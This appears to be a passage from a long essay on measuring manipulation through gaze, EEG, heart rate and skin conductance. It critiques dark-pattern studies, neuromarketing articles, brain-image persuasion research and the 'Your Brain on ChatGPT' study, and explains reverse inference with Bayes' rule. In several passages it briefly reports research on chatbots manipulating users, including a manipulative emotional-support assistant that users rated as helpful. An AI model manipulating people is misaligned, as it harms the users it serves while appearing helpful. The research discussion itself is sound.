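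Most of the relevant recordings come from research on deceptive patterns, or dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. The interface specialist Harry Brignull coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010. Mystery shoppers for the European Commission's *Behavioural study on unfair commercial practices in the digital environment* (2023) found at least one deceptive pattern on 97% of the most popular websites and apps used by EU consumers. In a narrower check, national consumer authorities found false countdown timers, hidden information or misdirection on about 40% of the 399 online shops they visited, according to a legal study for retail trade associations (Kuehling and Sauerborn, 2024).

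These counts measure how common the designs are but provide little evidence of their effect on people. In *A Systematic Review of User Experiments on the Effects of Dark Patterns*, Schaffner, Heysen and Chetty (2026) describe the evidence on real-world effects as diffuse. A few researchers have tried to add to that evidence by recording signals from users' eyes, brains, hearts and skin.

### Did anyone see the notice?

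Advertising labels and consent notices are the most promising cases for eye tracking, because they can't work unless people see them. Someone who misses the word "Sponsored" above a glowing review of the language course has less reason to discount the praise.

People see sharply only in an area about as wide as a thumb at arm's length, around the point they are looking at, and they can't read small print outside it. If a user's gaze never came near a notice, she almost certainly didn't read it. Few inferences from bodily measures are safer, because this one depends on the optics of the eye and needs no theory about emotions.

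Eye-tracking evidence still needs careful interpretation. Even a good tracker can be off by half a degree, or about half a centimetre on a screen at normal viewing distance, which is more than the height of a line of small print. If the notice sits directly above the payment button, the software may count some looks at the button as looks at the notice. A user may also know what a notice says without reading it, because she has seen it before.

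*Exploring Deceptive Patterns* (Jamalifard, Russell-Rose and Brignull, 2024) measured how soon and how long people look at terms and conditions. Ten master's students at Goldsmiths, University of London, signed up for Facebook and for Salesforce, a business software service. Facebook treated clicking the sign-up button as agreement to the terms (implicit consent), while Salesforce required users to tick a box (explicit consent). On average, participants first looked at the terms after 5.43 seconds on Facebook and 1.15 seconds on Salesforce, and looked at them for 0.36 seconds on Facebook and 0.77 seconds on Salesforce.

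The researchers conclude that a checkbox makes terms more noticeable. That may be right, but the two pages also differed in layout, wording and familiarity, any of which could have attracted attention. People also have to look at a checkbox to click on it, so some of the extra attention on the Salesforce page may have come from aiming the mouse.

The looking times are more informative than the difference between them. Adults read about four words a second. If the figures are total looking times, as the researchers' description suggests, the average participant had time to read one or two words of the terms on Facebook and about three on Salesforce. The checkbox may have made people look longer, but hardly anyone can have read the terms on either site.

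Even careful reading doesn't guarantee understanding. The FCA, the United Kingdom's financial regulator, tested how the design of a web page affected how well people understood financial products. Obscuring information generally reduced comprehension, especially of facts about the particular product, and simpler and better-timed information improved comprehension of some points. But the presentation made no difference to whether people could calculate interest payments, which depended on their financial literacy. A borrower could read every word about the interest rate and still not know what the loan would cost, and an eye tracker would record only the careful reading.

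If someone doesn't look at a notice, that is strong evidence that they didn't read it. Looking at it is only weak evidence that they understood it, and a short quiz tests understanding better and costs less.

### Six sign-up pages

Jamalifard and Russell-Rose (2025), in *Exploring the cognitive and emotional impact of deceptive patterns*, extended this work to more sites and added EEG. They recruited 30 more master's students from Goldsmiths. Twenty signed up for six services while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn used implicit consent, and Eventbrite, PayPal and Salesforce used a checkbox. The other ten wore EEG electrodes while deleting accounts. The researchers had classed Spotify, Instagram and Facebook as hard to cancel, and Quora, Pinterest and LinkedIn as easy.

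The study combines several instruments with interviews, much as the middle view recommends. But three of its four main conclusions contradict its own tables:

| Measure | Conclusion about the deceptive sites | Average on deceptive sites | Average on comparison sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until first look at the terms | Later | 243–286 milliseconds | 436–496 milliseconds |
| Time spent looking at the terms | Shorter | 4.4–4.8 seconds | 2.1–2.9 seconds |
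| Alpha waves | Weaker | 27.5–50.5 microvolts | 13.9–22.1 microvolts |
| Theta waves | Stronger | 36.8–85.5 microvolts | 19.3–35.3 microvolts |

For the sign-up pages, the mistake is probably in the tables. The researchers say their heat maps, which colour a page by where people looked, show little attention to the terms on the implicit-consent sites. The smaller study also found that people looked at the terms later and more briefly where consent was implicit. Perhaps somebody swapped the labels. Readers can't check this directly because the data are not public, but the researchers offer to share them on reasonable request.

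Swapping the labels back wouldn't fix every problem. Twenty people supposedly took almost exactly the same time to find the terms. On Salesforce, the standard deviation was 11 milliseconds, although the tracker took a reading only about every 17 milliseconds and the standard deviation for the same site in the earlier study was 600 milliseconds. Both papers also describe smoothing the gaze signal with a filter that removes changes faster than about one cycle every two seconds. The eyes jump several times a second, so a filter applied in that way would blur the movements the researchers wanted to time.

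The significance tests also have problems. The researchers compared the six sites using a Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether several groups differ. With six groups, the reported test statistics would give probabilities below one in a million, but the paper reports 0.0046 and 0.0032. The test would give those probabilities for twenty groups, and there were twenty participants, so the analysis may have compared people instead of sites. The researchers also used a Mann–Whitney U test to compare implicit with explicit consent. Its statistic can only be a whole or half number, but the reported values are 274.81 and 280.72.

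The task's construct validity is also questionable. The researchers call the implicit-consent pages examples of "hidden subscription", in which a service enrols people in recurring payments without clearly telling them, but opening a free Facebook account involves no such payment. At best, the task shows whether people notice terms and conditions, which is worth knowing but differs from whether a company has tricked them into paying.

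### Brain rhythms while deleting an account

The EEG results concern mental effort, for which the standard sign is stronger theta waves with weaker alpha waves. Theta waves, at 4 to 7 cycles a second, usually strengthen at the front of the head when people work harder. Alpha waves, at 8 to 12 cycles a second, are strongest at the back of the head and usually weaken when people concentrate on a visual task.

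Jamalifard and Russell-Rose report this pattern in their conclusion, but in their table both alpha and theta are stronger on every hard-to-cancel site than on any easy one. Elsewhere they describe "increased alpha and theta activity" as a sign of greater effort and frustration. If stronger and weaker alpha both count as effort, alpha can't be used to test whether the hard-to-cancel sites demanded more effort.

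The theta figures go in the expected direction, averaging about 56 microvolts on the hard sites and 25 on the easy ones. The researchers write that hard-to-cancel designs "significantly increase cognitive load" and report using a Friedman test, which compares several conditions experienced by the same people. But they give neither a test statistic nor a p-value, so readers can't judge whether the difference among ten people was larger than chance would likely produce.

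Much of the difference comes from Spotify, which scored 85 microvolts. Facebook, a hard site, scored 36.8, barely above Quora, an easy one, at 35.3. Participants already knew how to delete accounts on Facebook and Instagram but not on Spotify or Quora. Among both the hard and the easy sites, the one with the strongest theta was one whose procedure participants didn't know. The recordings may have picked up the effort of learning a new procedure, which any unfamiliar website requires.

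Movement could also have contributed. Two of the electrodes used to measure theta sit on the forehead just above the eyes, where blinks and eye movements produce large voltages. Someone hunting through menus for a delete button moves their eyes a lot. The researchers say they removed these artefacts, but both rhythms rose, at the front and back of the head, which is a reason to check how well the removal worked.

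The interviews were more informative. Participants watched a recording of their screen and described what they had been thinking, and software classified their language as positive, negative or neutral. It classified 16% as negative for the hard sites and 2.3% for the easy ones. Participants complained of buried settings and too many steps, and felt that Spotify had made cancelling difficult on purpose. Researchers could not have learned this from the strength of a brain rhythm. The EEG might have captured something participants couldn't put into words, but to show this, researchers would need to test whether it predicted an outcome, such as giving up halfway, better than the interviews did.

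In the earlier study, Jamalifard and colleagues instead used electrodes on the face to record the muscles that pull the mouth into a smile and draw the brows into a frown. Deleting a Facebook account produced larger peaks of muscle activity than deleting a Pinterest account. The researchers interpreted this as a stronger emotional response, but reported no statistical test of the difference.

### Pop-ups, slow pages and smiles

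If deceptive websites stress people, heart rate and skin conductance should rise. Miletić, Kljun and Čopič Pucihar (2024), in *UX Design*, looked for these changes in nine students aged 21 to 24, who tried to complete tasks on five existing websites. A wrist sensor measured heart rate and skin conductance, an eye tracker measured gaze and pupil size, and software classified facial expressions from video. After each task, the students rated their frustration on a standard workload questionnaire.

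The sites were chosen for their many deceptive patterns (one, a film-streaming site, hardly worked at all), and the measures disagreed about which was worst:

| Website | Frustration rating | Heart rate (beats a minute) | Negative expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| App downloads, with advertisements posing as download buttons | 32 | 98 | 27% |
| Sports streaming, with repeated pop-ups | 69 | 72 | 25% |
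| Amazon, with misleading search results | 33 | 89 | 42% |
| File sharing, with false links and redirects | 60 | 90 | 59% |
| Film streaming, largely broken | 81 | 102 | 28% |

Miletić and colleagues write that the pop-ups raised participants' heart rate, but in their table heart rate was lowest on the pop-up site, by 16 beats a minute. Participants found that site the second most frustrating. The app site had the lowest frustration rating and the second-highest heart rate. Averages from nine people can easily mislead, but these don't support using heart rate as a proxy for frustration.

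The researchers give no figures for skin conductance, but they report notable increases when participants failed at a task on the first attempt or had to keep closing pop-ups, and further increases while they waited for pages to load. A slow page may be irritating, but it isn't normally an attempt to steer anyone's decision. The study also had no comparison without deceptive patterns, as the researchers acknowledge, so it can't show how much of any response the deception caused. A better experiment would give people the same task on two equally fast versions of the same site, one with the pop-ups and one without.

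The facial measurements were equally hard to interpret. Many participants smiled while clearly frustrated, perhaps because they felt self-conscious in a laboratory. Software that treats a smile as a sign of pleasure would misclassify their reactions, and recordings from electrodes on the smiling muscle could mislead researchers in the same way.

Participants in this study often looked at the upper right corner of the window, where they expected to find the button for closing a pop-up. This suggests that they had recognised the advertisement as an obstacle and were trying to get rid of it. The observation is more promising than the study's averages. Such a glance is easier to interpret than a faster heartbeat because it is aimed at something, and researchers can check it against the next click. The study's researchers didn't report how often participants looked there, but these glances would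 be easy to count in a larger study.

### Obstruction and trickery

Lists of deceptive patterns include both hard-to-cancel accounts and hidden subscriptions, but Jamalifard and Russell-Rose point out that the first mainly obstruct people, while the second conceal something from them. A person struggling to leave Spotify knows what she wants and probably suspects that the company is making it difficult, whereas a person who has missed a renewal notice doesn't suspect anything.

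The measures therefore suit different definitions of manipulation. If manipulation works through pressure, it matters whether refusing is tiring or unpleasant, and a reliable measure of effort or frustration would help to show this. If it works through hidden influence, the same frustration may count against a finding of manipulation, because it can be a sign that the person has noticed what the company is doing. Gaze is more useful in that case, since it can support the claim that she never saw the information she needed. An investigator who records stress without deciding which definition applies won't know whether a high reading supports a finding of manipulation or counts against it.

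Signs of effort alone can't show even that a website is pressuring its users. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Evidence review of Online Choice Architecture and consumer and competition harm* uses the word "sludge" for friction that is excessive or unjustified, such as making customers call a premium-rate telephone number to cancel a subscription. That qualification matters because some friction is there for the user's benefit. Jamalifard and colleagues note that platforms need to stop people deleting their accounts by accident. A confirmation screen that protects family photographs might produce the same theta waves as one designed to wear the customer down. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to look at what the extra step is for.

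### Manipulation that feels easy

All the stress-based studies assume that a deceptive design is unpleasant to use. Many are, and people complain about them, but a company that wants customers to accept automatic renewal benefits from making it easy to accept. If the box is already ticked and the site has stored the customer's card, she can buy the course with one click and feel only mild satisfaction.

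Kuehling and Sauerborn make a similar point about ordinary web design. Showing the most popular options on the first screen and the others on a second influences what people choose, yet users may find it particularly convenient. Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues (2021), in *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, write that online services use manipulative designs to get people to "mindlessly accept" the harvesting of their personal data, among other things, and someone who accepts mindlessly is unlikely to feel much strain.

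Ratings of annoyance are a poor guide here because they depend on knowing about the trick. Miletić and colleagues also asked 39 people to rate eleven deceptive patterns from 1 to 10. Hidden costs scored 8.85, and tricking users into sharing more personal information scored 8.92. But each question came with a description and a picture explaining the pattern. A shopper who hasn't noticed a hidden cost has no reason to be annoyed by it. She may be furious when the charge appears on her bank statement months later, but skin conductance measured while she shopped would miss that reaction.

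Honest designs can also demand more effort than deceptive ones. Jamalifard and Russell-Rose acknowledge that more detailed information or additional steps can temporarily increase mental load and make users less satisfied. A consent form that gets people to stop and think may therefore produce stronger signs of effort than a pre-ticked box, and a regulator who treated those signs as a warning would then investigate the honest form instead of the deceptive one.

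Chatbots may be especially good at creating this kind of ease because they can be friendly and save people work. Sabour and colleagues assigned users to either a manipulative or a neutral assistant for emotional problems, and the two groups found their assistants about equally helpful. There is little reason to expect that a stress sensor would have distinguished the groups.

Where a design causes no distress, it makes more sense to ask whether people got what they wanted. Kuehling and Sauerborn suggest asking the consumer directly, "Did you really want that?" This is easier to answer than a question about what influenced her, because she needs to know only her own preference, not what caused her decision. *The transaction test*, by Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues, compares people's choices with preferences measured beforehand, which avoids relying on hindsight.

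Eye tracking is still somewhat useful when the user is relaxed. If her heartbeat stays steady while she buys a language course, the offer could be honest or a well-made trick. But if her gaze never reached the line about automatic renewal, an investigator has good evidence that she didn't read it, and can then ask why the company put it where it did.

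## The case for false authority: why brain and body data may persuade more than they prove

Suppose a consumer group accuses the company selling the language course of manipulating its customers. The group could produce records showing that the half-price offer has been "ending tonight" for six months. It could also produce a colour picture of a customer's brain as she read about the deadline, with a bright patch over a region associated with anxiety. The records are far better evidence because they show that the deadline was false, but sceptics worry that the picture would persuade more people.

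Critics argue that brain and body recordings contain little information about manipulation, yet people believe a claim more readily when it comes with a brain scan. If the recordings were merely weak evidence, the problem would be modest, because people who knew this could discount them. The charge of false authority depends on the scan making people more likely to believe the claim, an effect researchers can measure.

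### The swing voters

In November 2007, a year before the American presidential election, the New York Times published *This Is Your Brain on Politics* (Iacoboni, Freedman and colleagues, 2007), an opinion article based on brain scans of undecided voters. Ten male and ten female volunteers each spent nearly an hour in an fMRI scanner. They looked at photographs of the leading candidates, watched extracts from the candidates' speeches and then saw the photographs again. Before and after the scan, they rated each candidate from 0 to 10. The team included neuroscientists from the University of California, Los Angeles, and three people from FKF Applied Research, a company that sold marketing studies based on fMRI.

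The team treated activity in particular brain regions as direct evidence of feelings. When photographs of Mitt Romney produced activity in the amygdala, they wrote that he made voters anxious. In people who disliked John Edwards, they linked activity in the insula to disgust. Voters who had rated Hillary Clinton unfavourably showed activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, and the team thought these voters might be "battling unacknowledged impulses to like" her. Fred Thompson seemed to inspire more empathy than Rudy Giuliani, although this "did not show up" in the voters' questionnaires.

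For Clinton and Thompson, the team preferred the brain scans to what voters said. It treated the scans as ground truth, but without the sales figures or step counts that other researchers used to check theirs.

Three days later, the newspaper printed a letter from 17 cognitive neuroscientists (reproduced in *This Is Your Brain on Additional Critiques*, Neurocritic, 2007). The neuroscientists objected that each brain region takes part in many mental states, so activity in one region can't show that a person is anxious. Russell Poldrack, who drafted the letter, told Miller that the article was "closer to astrology than it was to real science" (*Growing Pains for fMRI*, 2008).

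In *This is Your Brain on Politics (Farah Guest Post)*, the neuroscientist Martha Farah (2007) raised a different objection, to the number of ways the team had divided its data. Some findings were about men only, or about the voters who liked a candidate least. Others concerned photographs but not videos, or the start of the session but not the end. With so many possible comparisons among 20 people, some interpretable pattern was almost bound to appear, and she compared the results to tea leaves. She saw no sign that the team had mishandled the images, and she thought fMRI might one day reveal political attitudes.

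Farah also proposed a test in which the team would scan people looking at public figures they were already known to like or dislike, then interpret the scans without knowing who was looking at whom. If the interpretations matched the known attitudes, she would have reason to trust the method, but without such a test she remained sceptical.

Iacoboni (2008), in *Brain and politics 2.0*, replied that brain activity is a "probabilistic marker" of mental states. He argued that amygdala activity was more likely to indicate anxiety than happiness, because more than 1,000 published papers linked the amygdala with anxiety and fewer than 100 linked it with happiness. Poldrack (2008) accepted the principle but disputed the numbers. A search for "reward" instead of "happiness" found 585 papers, and anxiety had more partly because researchers had been studying its link with the amygdala for 30 years.

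Iacoboni also made the fair point that several of his critics had drawn similar inferences in their own papers. Poldrack accepted this and said he had objected so strongly because the article used the method carelessly and without caveats. In *Brain and politics 2.2*, Iacoboni (2008) answered that caveats had not fitted the length and style of a newspaper article. That may be true, but newspaper readers were the least able to supply the missing caveats themselves.

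The team had written that Barack Obama and John McCain "have work to do" because their pictures and speeches produced so little brain activity, but both men went on to become their parties' nominees. This doesn't prove much, since mainly party supporters, not swing voters, choose nominees. Still, the volunteers had rated Obama relatively high on the questionnaire before their scans, and that rating fit his nomination better than the scans did.

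Farah expected the scanner to attract more attention, and possibly more public belief, than questionnaires or facial expressions. Iacoboni's account supports her prediction about attention. He wrote that the newspaper received about 800 submissions a day and typically published three, yet it gave this study of 20 people a whole page, with the first colour figures to accompany one of its opinion articles. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which had a researcher on the team, announced in *Researchers peer into voters' brains* that the team "got inside voters' brains".

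### Love and the iPhone

Four years later, the same newspaper published a similar article, *You Love Your iPhone. Literally* (Lindstrom, 2011), in which the branding consultant Martin Lindstrom investigated whether people were addicted to their phones. He and the company MindSign Neuromarketing scanned eight men and eight women aged 18 to 25 while they heard or watched an iPhone ringing and vibrating. He reported a "flurry of activation" in the insula, which he associated with love and compassion. He concluded that the volunteers loved their iPhones and that their brains showed none of the classic signs of addiction.

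The 2007 article had treated insula activity as a sign of disgust. Lindstrom's readers would have known this only if they remembered that article.

Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists from seven countries wrote to the New York Times, according to Research Live's *Lindstrom brain science claims 'unsupported'*. In the uncut letter, which Poldrack (2011) posted online as *NYT Letter to the Editor*, they say that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain-imaging studies, and that in studies of decision-making its activity is more often linked to negative emotions than to positive ones. They also complained that the newspaper had published "extravagant claims" that had not gone through scientific review.

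Lindstrom responded in comments on several blogs, which the psychologist Tal Yarkoni, one of the signatories, quoted in full. Lindstrom described an earlier project that had scanned more than 2,000 people and cost over seven million dollars, listed his collaborators' qualifications, and said that MindSign had obtained "completely reproducible results". He did not mention the insula. He was appealing to authority, because the size and cost of a different project were not evidence of what insula activity meant in these 16 people.

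Lindstrom's article was the most emailed on the newspaper's website for a day or two, and Yarkoni thought only a tiny fraction of its readers would ever see the rebuttal. He was encouraged, though, that scientists had written dozens of critical blog posts within 48 hours. Neither the emails nor the blog posts show how many readers were convinced. People forward articles they find funny or absurd, and a story about loving one's phone might have spread just as well without brain scans.

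### Brain pictures

*Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2007) tested whether brain pictures make people more credulous. In the first experiment, 156 students read three short articles about made-up research with bad reasoning. One article claimed that watching television improves mathematical ability because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. Each student saw one article with a brain picture, one with a bar chart and one with text alone, and rated on a four-point scale whether the scientific reasoning made sense. Ratings were highest for articles with a brain picture.

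A second experiment, with 128 students, compared brain pictures with equally colourful maps of activity across the scalp. The brain pictures did slightly better, but the difference would be statistically significant only on a one-sided test. In the third experiment, 108 students read a real BBC article about using brain scans to detect lies, and those who saw a brain picture agreed more with its conclusion. The three experiments had small to medium effect sizes of 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40.

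Other researchers cited these results widely and often exaggerated them. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, had hoped to build on the finding but had trouble reproducing it. They then repeated the third experiment, which had produced the largest effect, ten times with 1,971 people in total. Combined with the original data, their results gave a difference of 0.07 points on the four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 points originally.

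Michael and colleagues also found that, in the original data, the brain picture made more difference when the article included experts criticising the research. If pictures lent authority, criticism should have weakened the effect, so this was an early hint that the result might be a fluke.

Martha Farah and Cayce Hook tested 988 people and found little or no effect of brain pictures, although Farah had expected brain imaging to gain extra credibility. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) lists their experiments among several that failed to find an effect of pictures. Farah and Hook also noticed that the original comparison with bar charts was unfair. The bars showed only the total activity in the temporal lobe, whereas the brain pictures showed activity of similar shape in similar places. The articles argued from the similarity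 of the activity, so the brain pictures were slightly better evidence, and a sensible reader might have given them more weight.

Sceptics should therefore drop the claim that colourful brain pictures overpower people's judgement. Farah and Hook suggest that it became popular partly because it sounded right to people who already distrusted brain imaging.

### Irrelevant neuroscience in words

The evidence about wording is stronger. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation to rate. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. A bad one just restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when judging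 what others know. Half of the explanations also mentioned that brain scans pointed to frontal lobe circuitry known to be involved in self-knowledge, a detail that added nothing to the explanation.

The irrelevant neuroscience raised novices' average rating of bad explanations from −0.73 to 0.16 on a scale from −3 to 3, but barely affected their rating of good ones. Students taking a neuroscience course also found bad explanations more satisfying when they mentioned the brain. Experts did not, and they found good explanations less satisfying when they included irrelevant neuroscience.

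Michael and colleagues also repeated this experiment, using only the bad explanations. Across their five attempts and the original study, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.57). The same laboratory found almost no effect of pictures but a clear effect of words, so careless methods are unlikely to explain the result with pictures.

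Pictures might still matter when the text doesn't mention the brain. McCabe and Castel added pictures to articles that were already about brain research, so the text may already have produced most of the effect. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins describe an experiment by Diego Fernandez-Duque and others that fits this idea. People preferred explanations with irrelevant neuroscience to those without it, but adding a brain image made no further difference.

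The effect of wording also varies with the reader and the topic. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, collected ratings from 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen over 15 years, using only the "curse of knowledge" example. On a scale from −2 to 2, irrelevant neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed the bad one's. The team then tested 430 people online with all 18 of the original findings, and irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less scientific expertise. The topic affected ratings about as much as the explanation's quality did, so a result from one example may not apply to others.

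Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments on lay readers, in which adding neuroscience had an average effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Words had more effect than pictures. After seeing the data, the analysts noticed that the effect depended on what people had to judge. In experiments that gave different people different versions, neuroscience increased satisfaction, perceived quality and the feeling of having understood by 0.28 standard deviations, but increased agreement with the claim by only 0.09. This means a random reader of the version with neuroscience would agree more than a random reader of the plain version about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if neuroscience had no effect.

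EEG results might therefore make a regulator's report on a chatbot seem more illuminating without persuading many more people that the chatbot had manipulated anyone. That danger is much milder than sceptics often suggest. Courts may be an exception, and a dispute about manipulation could well end up there. Michael and colleagues mention an experiment in which mock jurors returned more guilty verdicts when they read fMRI evidence that the defendant was lying. The evidence had less influence when the jurors also heard its validity questioned, which is a good reason to let the other side cross-examine whoever did the scanning.

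Prior beliefs also affect how persuasive people find brain data. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, asked people to read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. People judged the study sound and the neuroscience persuasive when the result agreed with what they already believed, and rated the same study poorly when it didn't. If this holds for AI, brain data would mainly confirm the views of people who already thought chatbots were bad for them.

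### Your Brain on ChatGPT

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues recorded EEG from 54 people while they wrote short essays. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third wrote without help. Each person stayed in the same condition for three sessions. In a fourth session, 18 people from the ChatGPT and unaided groups returned and swapped conditions.

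The researchers estimated how strongly activity at each electrode influenced activity at the others. These connections were strongest in the people who wrote unaided, weaker in those who used the search engine and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. In the fourth session, people who had previously relied on ChatGPT also showed weaker connections than practised unaided writers had. The researchers described this as a possible build-up of "cognitive debt", in which someone saves effort now but thinks less well later.

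Kosmyna and her colleagues compared groups during a writing task. Within days, the study was world news. Time magazine reported that ChatGPT might be eroding critical thinking skills, and The Hill linked its use to cognitive decline. The researchers had measured neither, and a test of decline would have required measuring the same people's abilities before and after a long period of use.

The researchers tried to restrain the coverage. On the project's website, they asked journalists not to use terms such as "dumb", "brain rot", "damage" and "brain scans". They acknowledged that their sample was small and came from universities in one area, and that they had tested only one chatbot. But they had also given the paper a catchy title, and phrases like "cognitive debt" encouraged some of the headlines they later regretted. They also released the paper before peer review. Kosmyna told Time that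 she had done so because she feared policymakers would soon bring chatbots into kindergartens.

Vitomir Kovanovic and Rebecca Marrone, who study education at the University of South Australia, offered a simpler explanation of the fourth session's results in an article for The Conversation. The people who had always written unaided had already practised three times, while those switching from ChatGPT were writing unaided for the first time, so the difference between them might reflect practice rather than cognitive debt. The comparison would have been fairer if the former ChatGPT users had also had three unaided sessions.

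In a longer comment on the paper, Stankovic, Hirche and colleagues praised the researchers for collecting a valuable dataset but recommended a more conservative interpretation. They cited the small sample, problems with the EEG analysis, inconsistencies in the reported results and a lack of detail about the procedures. The EEG analysis matters especially because 32 electrodes give 992 directed connections in every frequency band. With so many connections and so few people, the results can depend heavily on analysis choices that most readers can't evaluate.

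The most striking result came from asking participants to quote their own essays. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just produced, compared with two of the 18 in each of the other groups. Even this result has an innocent explanation, since people remember sentences better when they have composed them. But it is easy to understand and repeat, and it suggests more clearly than the EEG what the users missed by handing the work to ChatGPT.

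The study also did not test manipulation. Nobody was trying to change the participants' minds, and those who used ChatGPT knew it was helping them write. A campaigner could still present the weak connections as proof that chatbots manipulate people by bypassing their judgement, although the same recording would fit someone who had sensibly delegated a dull task.

### Questionnaires and scores can mislead too

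Defenders of bodily measures can reply that other numbers also gain more trust than they deserve. Michael and colleagues mention that Kimmo Eriksson added a meaningless equation to research summaries and found that many readers with postgraduate degrees thought better of the summaries. Väth and colleagues cite evidence that readers in several sciences prefer explanations containing irrelevant details about smaller parts or more basic processes. People seem to be impressed by technical detail in general, including neuroscience.

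Measures used in research on manipulative AI can also mislead. Users gave Sabour and colleagues' manipulative assistant high ratings for helpfulness. If a company advertised similar ratings, they would sound like evidence that its product was harmless. A benchmark score can also make a model look more manipulative than it is. In most of Akbulut and colleagues' comparisons, the model had much the same effect whether or not it was instructed to use manipulative cues. Someone who saw only the counts of those cues might conclude that the instruction had made the model three times as good at manipulating people.

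This reply is right about questionnaires and benchmarks, but it doesn't make a weak brain measure stronger. Flaws are also easier to find in a questionnaire, where anyone can see that "Was the assistant helpful?" isn't about manipulation. A reader may need the raw recordings and several weeks to find a comparable flaw in an EEG study. Benchmarks that use one language model to grade another fall in between, because outsiders can read the conversations and check the grades. Farah's blind test would suit all these measures.

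## Can a mental process be inferred from a bodily response?

Suppose the user reading about the half-price offer wears electrodes on her fingers, and her skin conductance jumps two seconds after the sentence about the deadline. The electrodes record only sweat, so an investigator who concludes that the deadline made her feel pressured needs an argument linking the sweat to the feeling. Such an argument is called a reverse inference, and the neuroscientists who criticised the brain scans of swing voters were objecting to careless reverse inferences.

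### The form of the argument

Most brain-imaging experiments reason forwards. Researchers give people a task that they believe requires some mental process, such as understanding words, and see which parts of the brain become active. Reverse inference starts from the activity and works back to the process. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, published the standard critique in 2006 and set the argument out roughly like this:

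1. In this study, brain area Z was active while people did task A.
2. In other studies, area Z was active when people were supposedly using mental process X.
3. Therefore, people used process X while doing task A.

Poldrack complained of an "epidemic" of such reasoning and admitted that his own papers contained it. In one of his examples, researchers found that part of the brain's reward system was more active in rats when they were suckling pups than when they received cocaine, and concluded that suckling is more rewarding.

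If mental process X activates brain area Z, and area Z is active, a person may be using process X, but that conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. An everyday example is concluding that it has rained because the grass is wet, when someone may have left a sprinkler on. The inference about the brain would be valid if area Z were active only when people used process X, but most brain areas take part in several processes.

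An invalid argument can still provide evidence. Wet grass, for example, is a decent reason to suspect rain. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used the term abduction for this sort of reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation. Doctors rely on it to diagnose illnesses from symptoms. Poldrack accepted in 2006 that reverse inference could be useful in this way. In *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, Poldrack (2013) regretted that peer reviewers had begun to write of the "reverse inference fallacy", a phrase he said he would never use in a review. He had wanted people to work out how much evidence a response provides.

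### Bayes' rule and Broca's area

Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of probabilities. The vertical bar means "given":

P(process | response) = P(response | process) × P(process) ÷ P(response)

P(process) is the probability, before anyone looks at the recording, that the process is taking place. P(response) is the overall probability of the response, with or without the process. Poldrack illustrates the rule with the weather. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, 30% of days are cloudy, and it never rains without clouds. Then 20 of every 30 cloudy days have rain, so seeing clouds raises the probability of rain from 20% to only 67%, even though every rainy day is cloudy.

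The rule is easier to use with odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false:

odds after the recording = odds before the recording × selectivity

A response's selectivity is how often it occurs when the mental process is present, divided by how often it occurs when the process is absent. Statisticians call this ratio a Bayes factor. A response that occurs equally often in both cases has a selectivity of 1 and provides no evidence of the process.

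Poldrack estimated the selectivity of Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe that scientists have linked to speech. He looked for activity within a 20-millimetre cube in this area, using BrainMap, a database that then contained 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers.

| | Comparisons about language | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |

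The area was active in 19% of the comparisons about language and 8% of the others, which gives a Bayes factor of 2.3. If someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a task involves language, seeing activity there should raise that to 69%. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence, and one above 10 is strong.

A starting probability of 50% is also generous. Only 27% of the comparisons in the database were about language, and starting from that figure gives 45%, which means that more than half of the comparisons in which this "language area" was active weren't about language. Poldrack points out that the starting probability will usually be fairly low when researchers infer a process that their task didn't directly target, which is when they are most tempted to use reverse inference.

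The Bayes factor also depends on the size of the region. It rose to 4.5 with a 4-millimetre cube and fell to 1.7 with a 40-millimetre cube. One possible reason is that a large cube includes both patches devoted to language and patches with more general functions, which Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012) reported are next to each other in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*. Broca's area as researchers often define it has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube, so many everyday claims about it rest on weaker evidence than in Poldrack's main calculation.

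These figures are rough because they depend on which experiments scientists chose to run and publish, and because BrainMap sorted experiments into broad categories such as "language" and "memory". Poldrack used the exercise to show that researchers could estimate selectivity instead of assuming it.

### An invented example

The same arithmetic applies to a sensor worn by someone using a chatbot. In an invented example, 1,000 people use the shopping chatbot and it manipulates 100 of them. A bodily response occurs in 70% of the manipulated users. The table shows what happens if it also occurs in 40% of the others, or in only 10%.

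| Response in unmanipulated users | Manipulated users who respond | Unmanipulated users who respond | Probability that a user who responds was manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70 of 100 | 360 of 900 | 16% |
| 10% | 70 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 44% |

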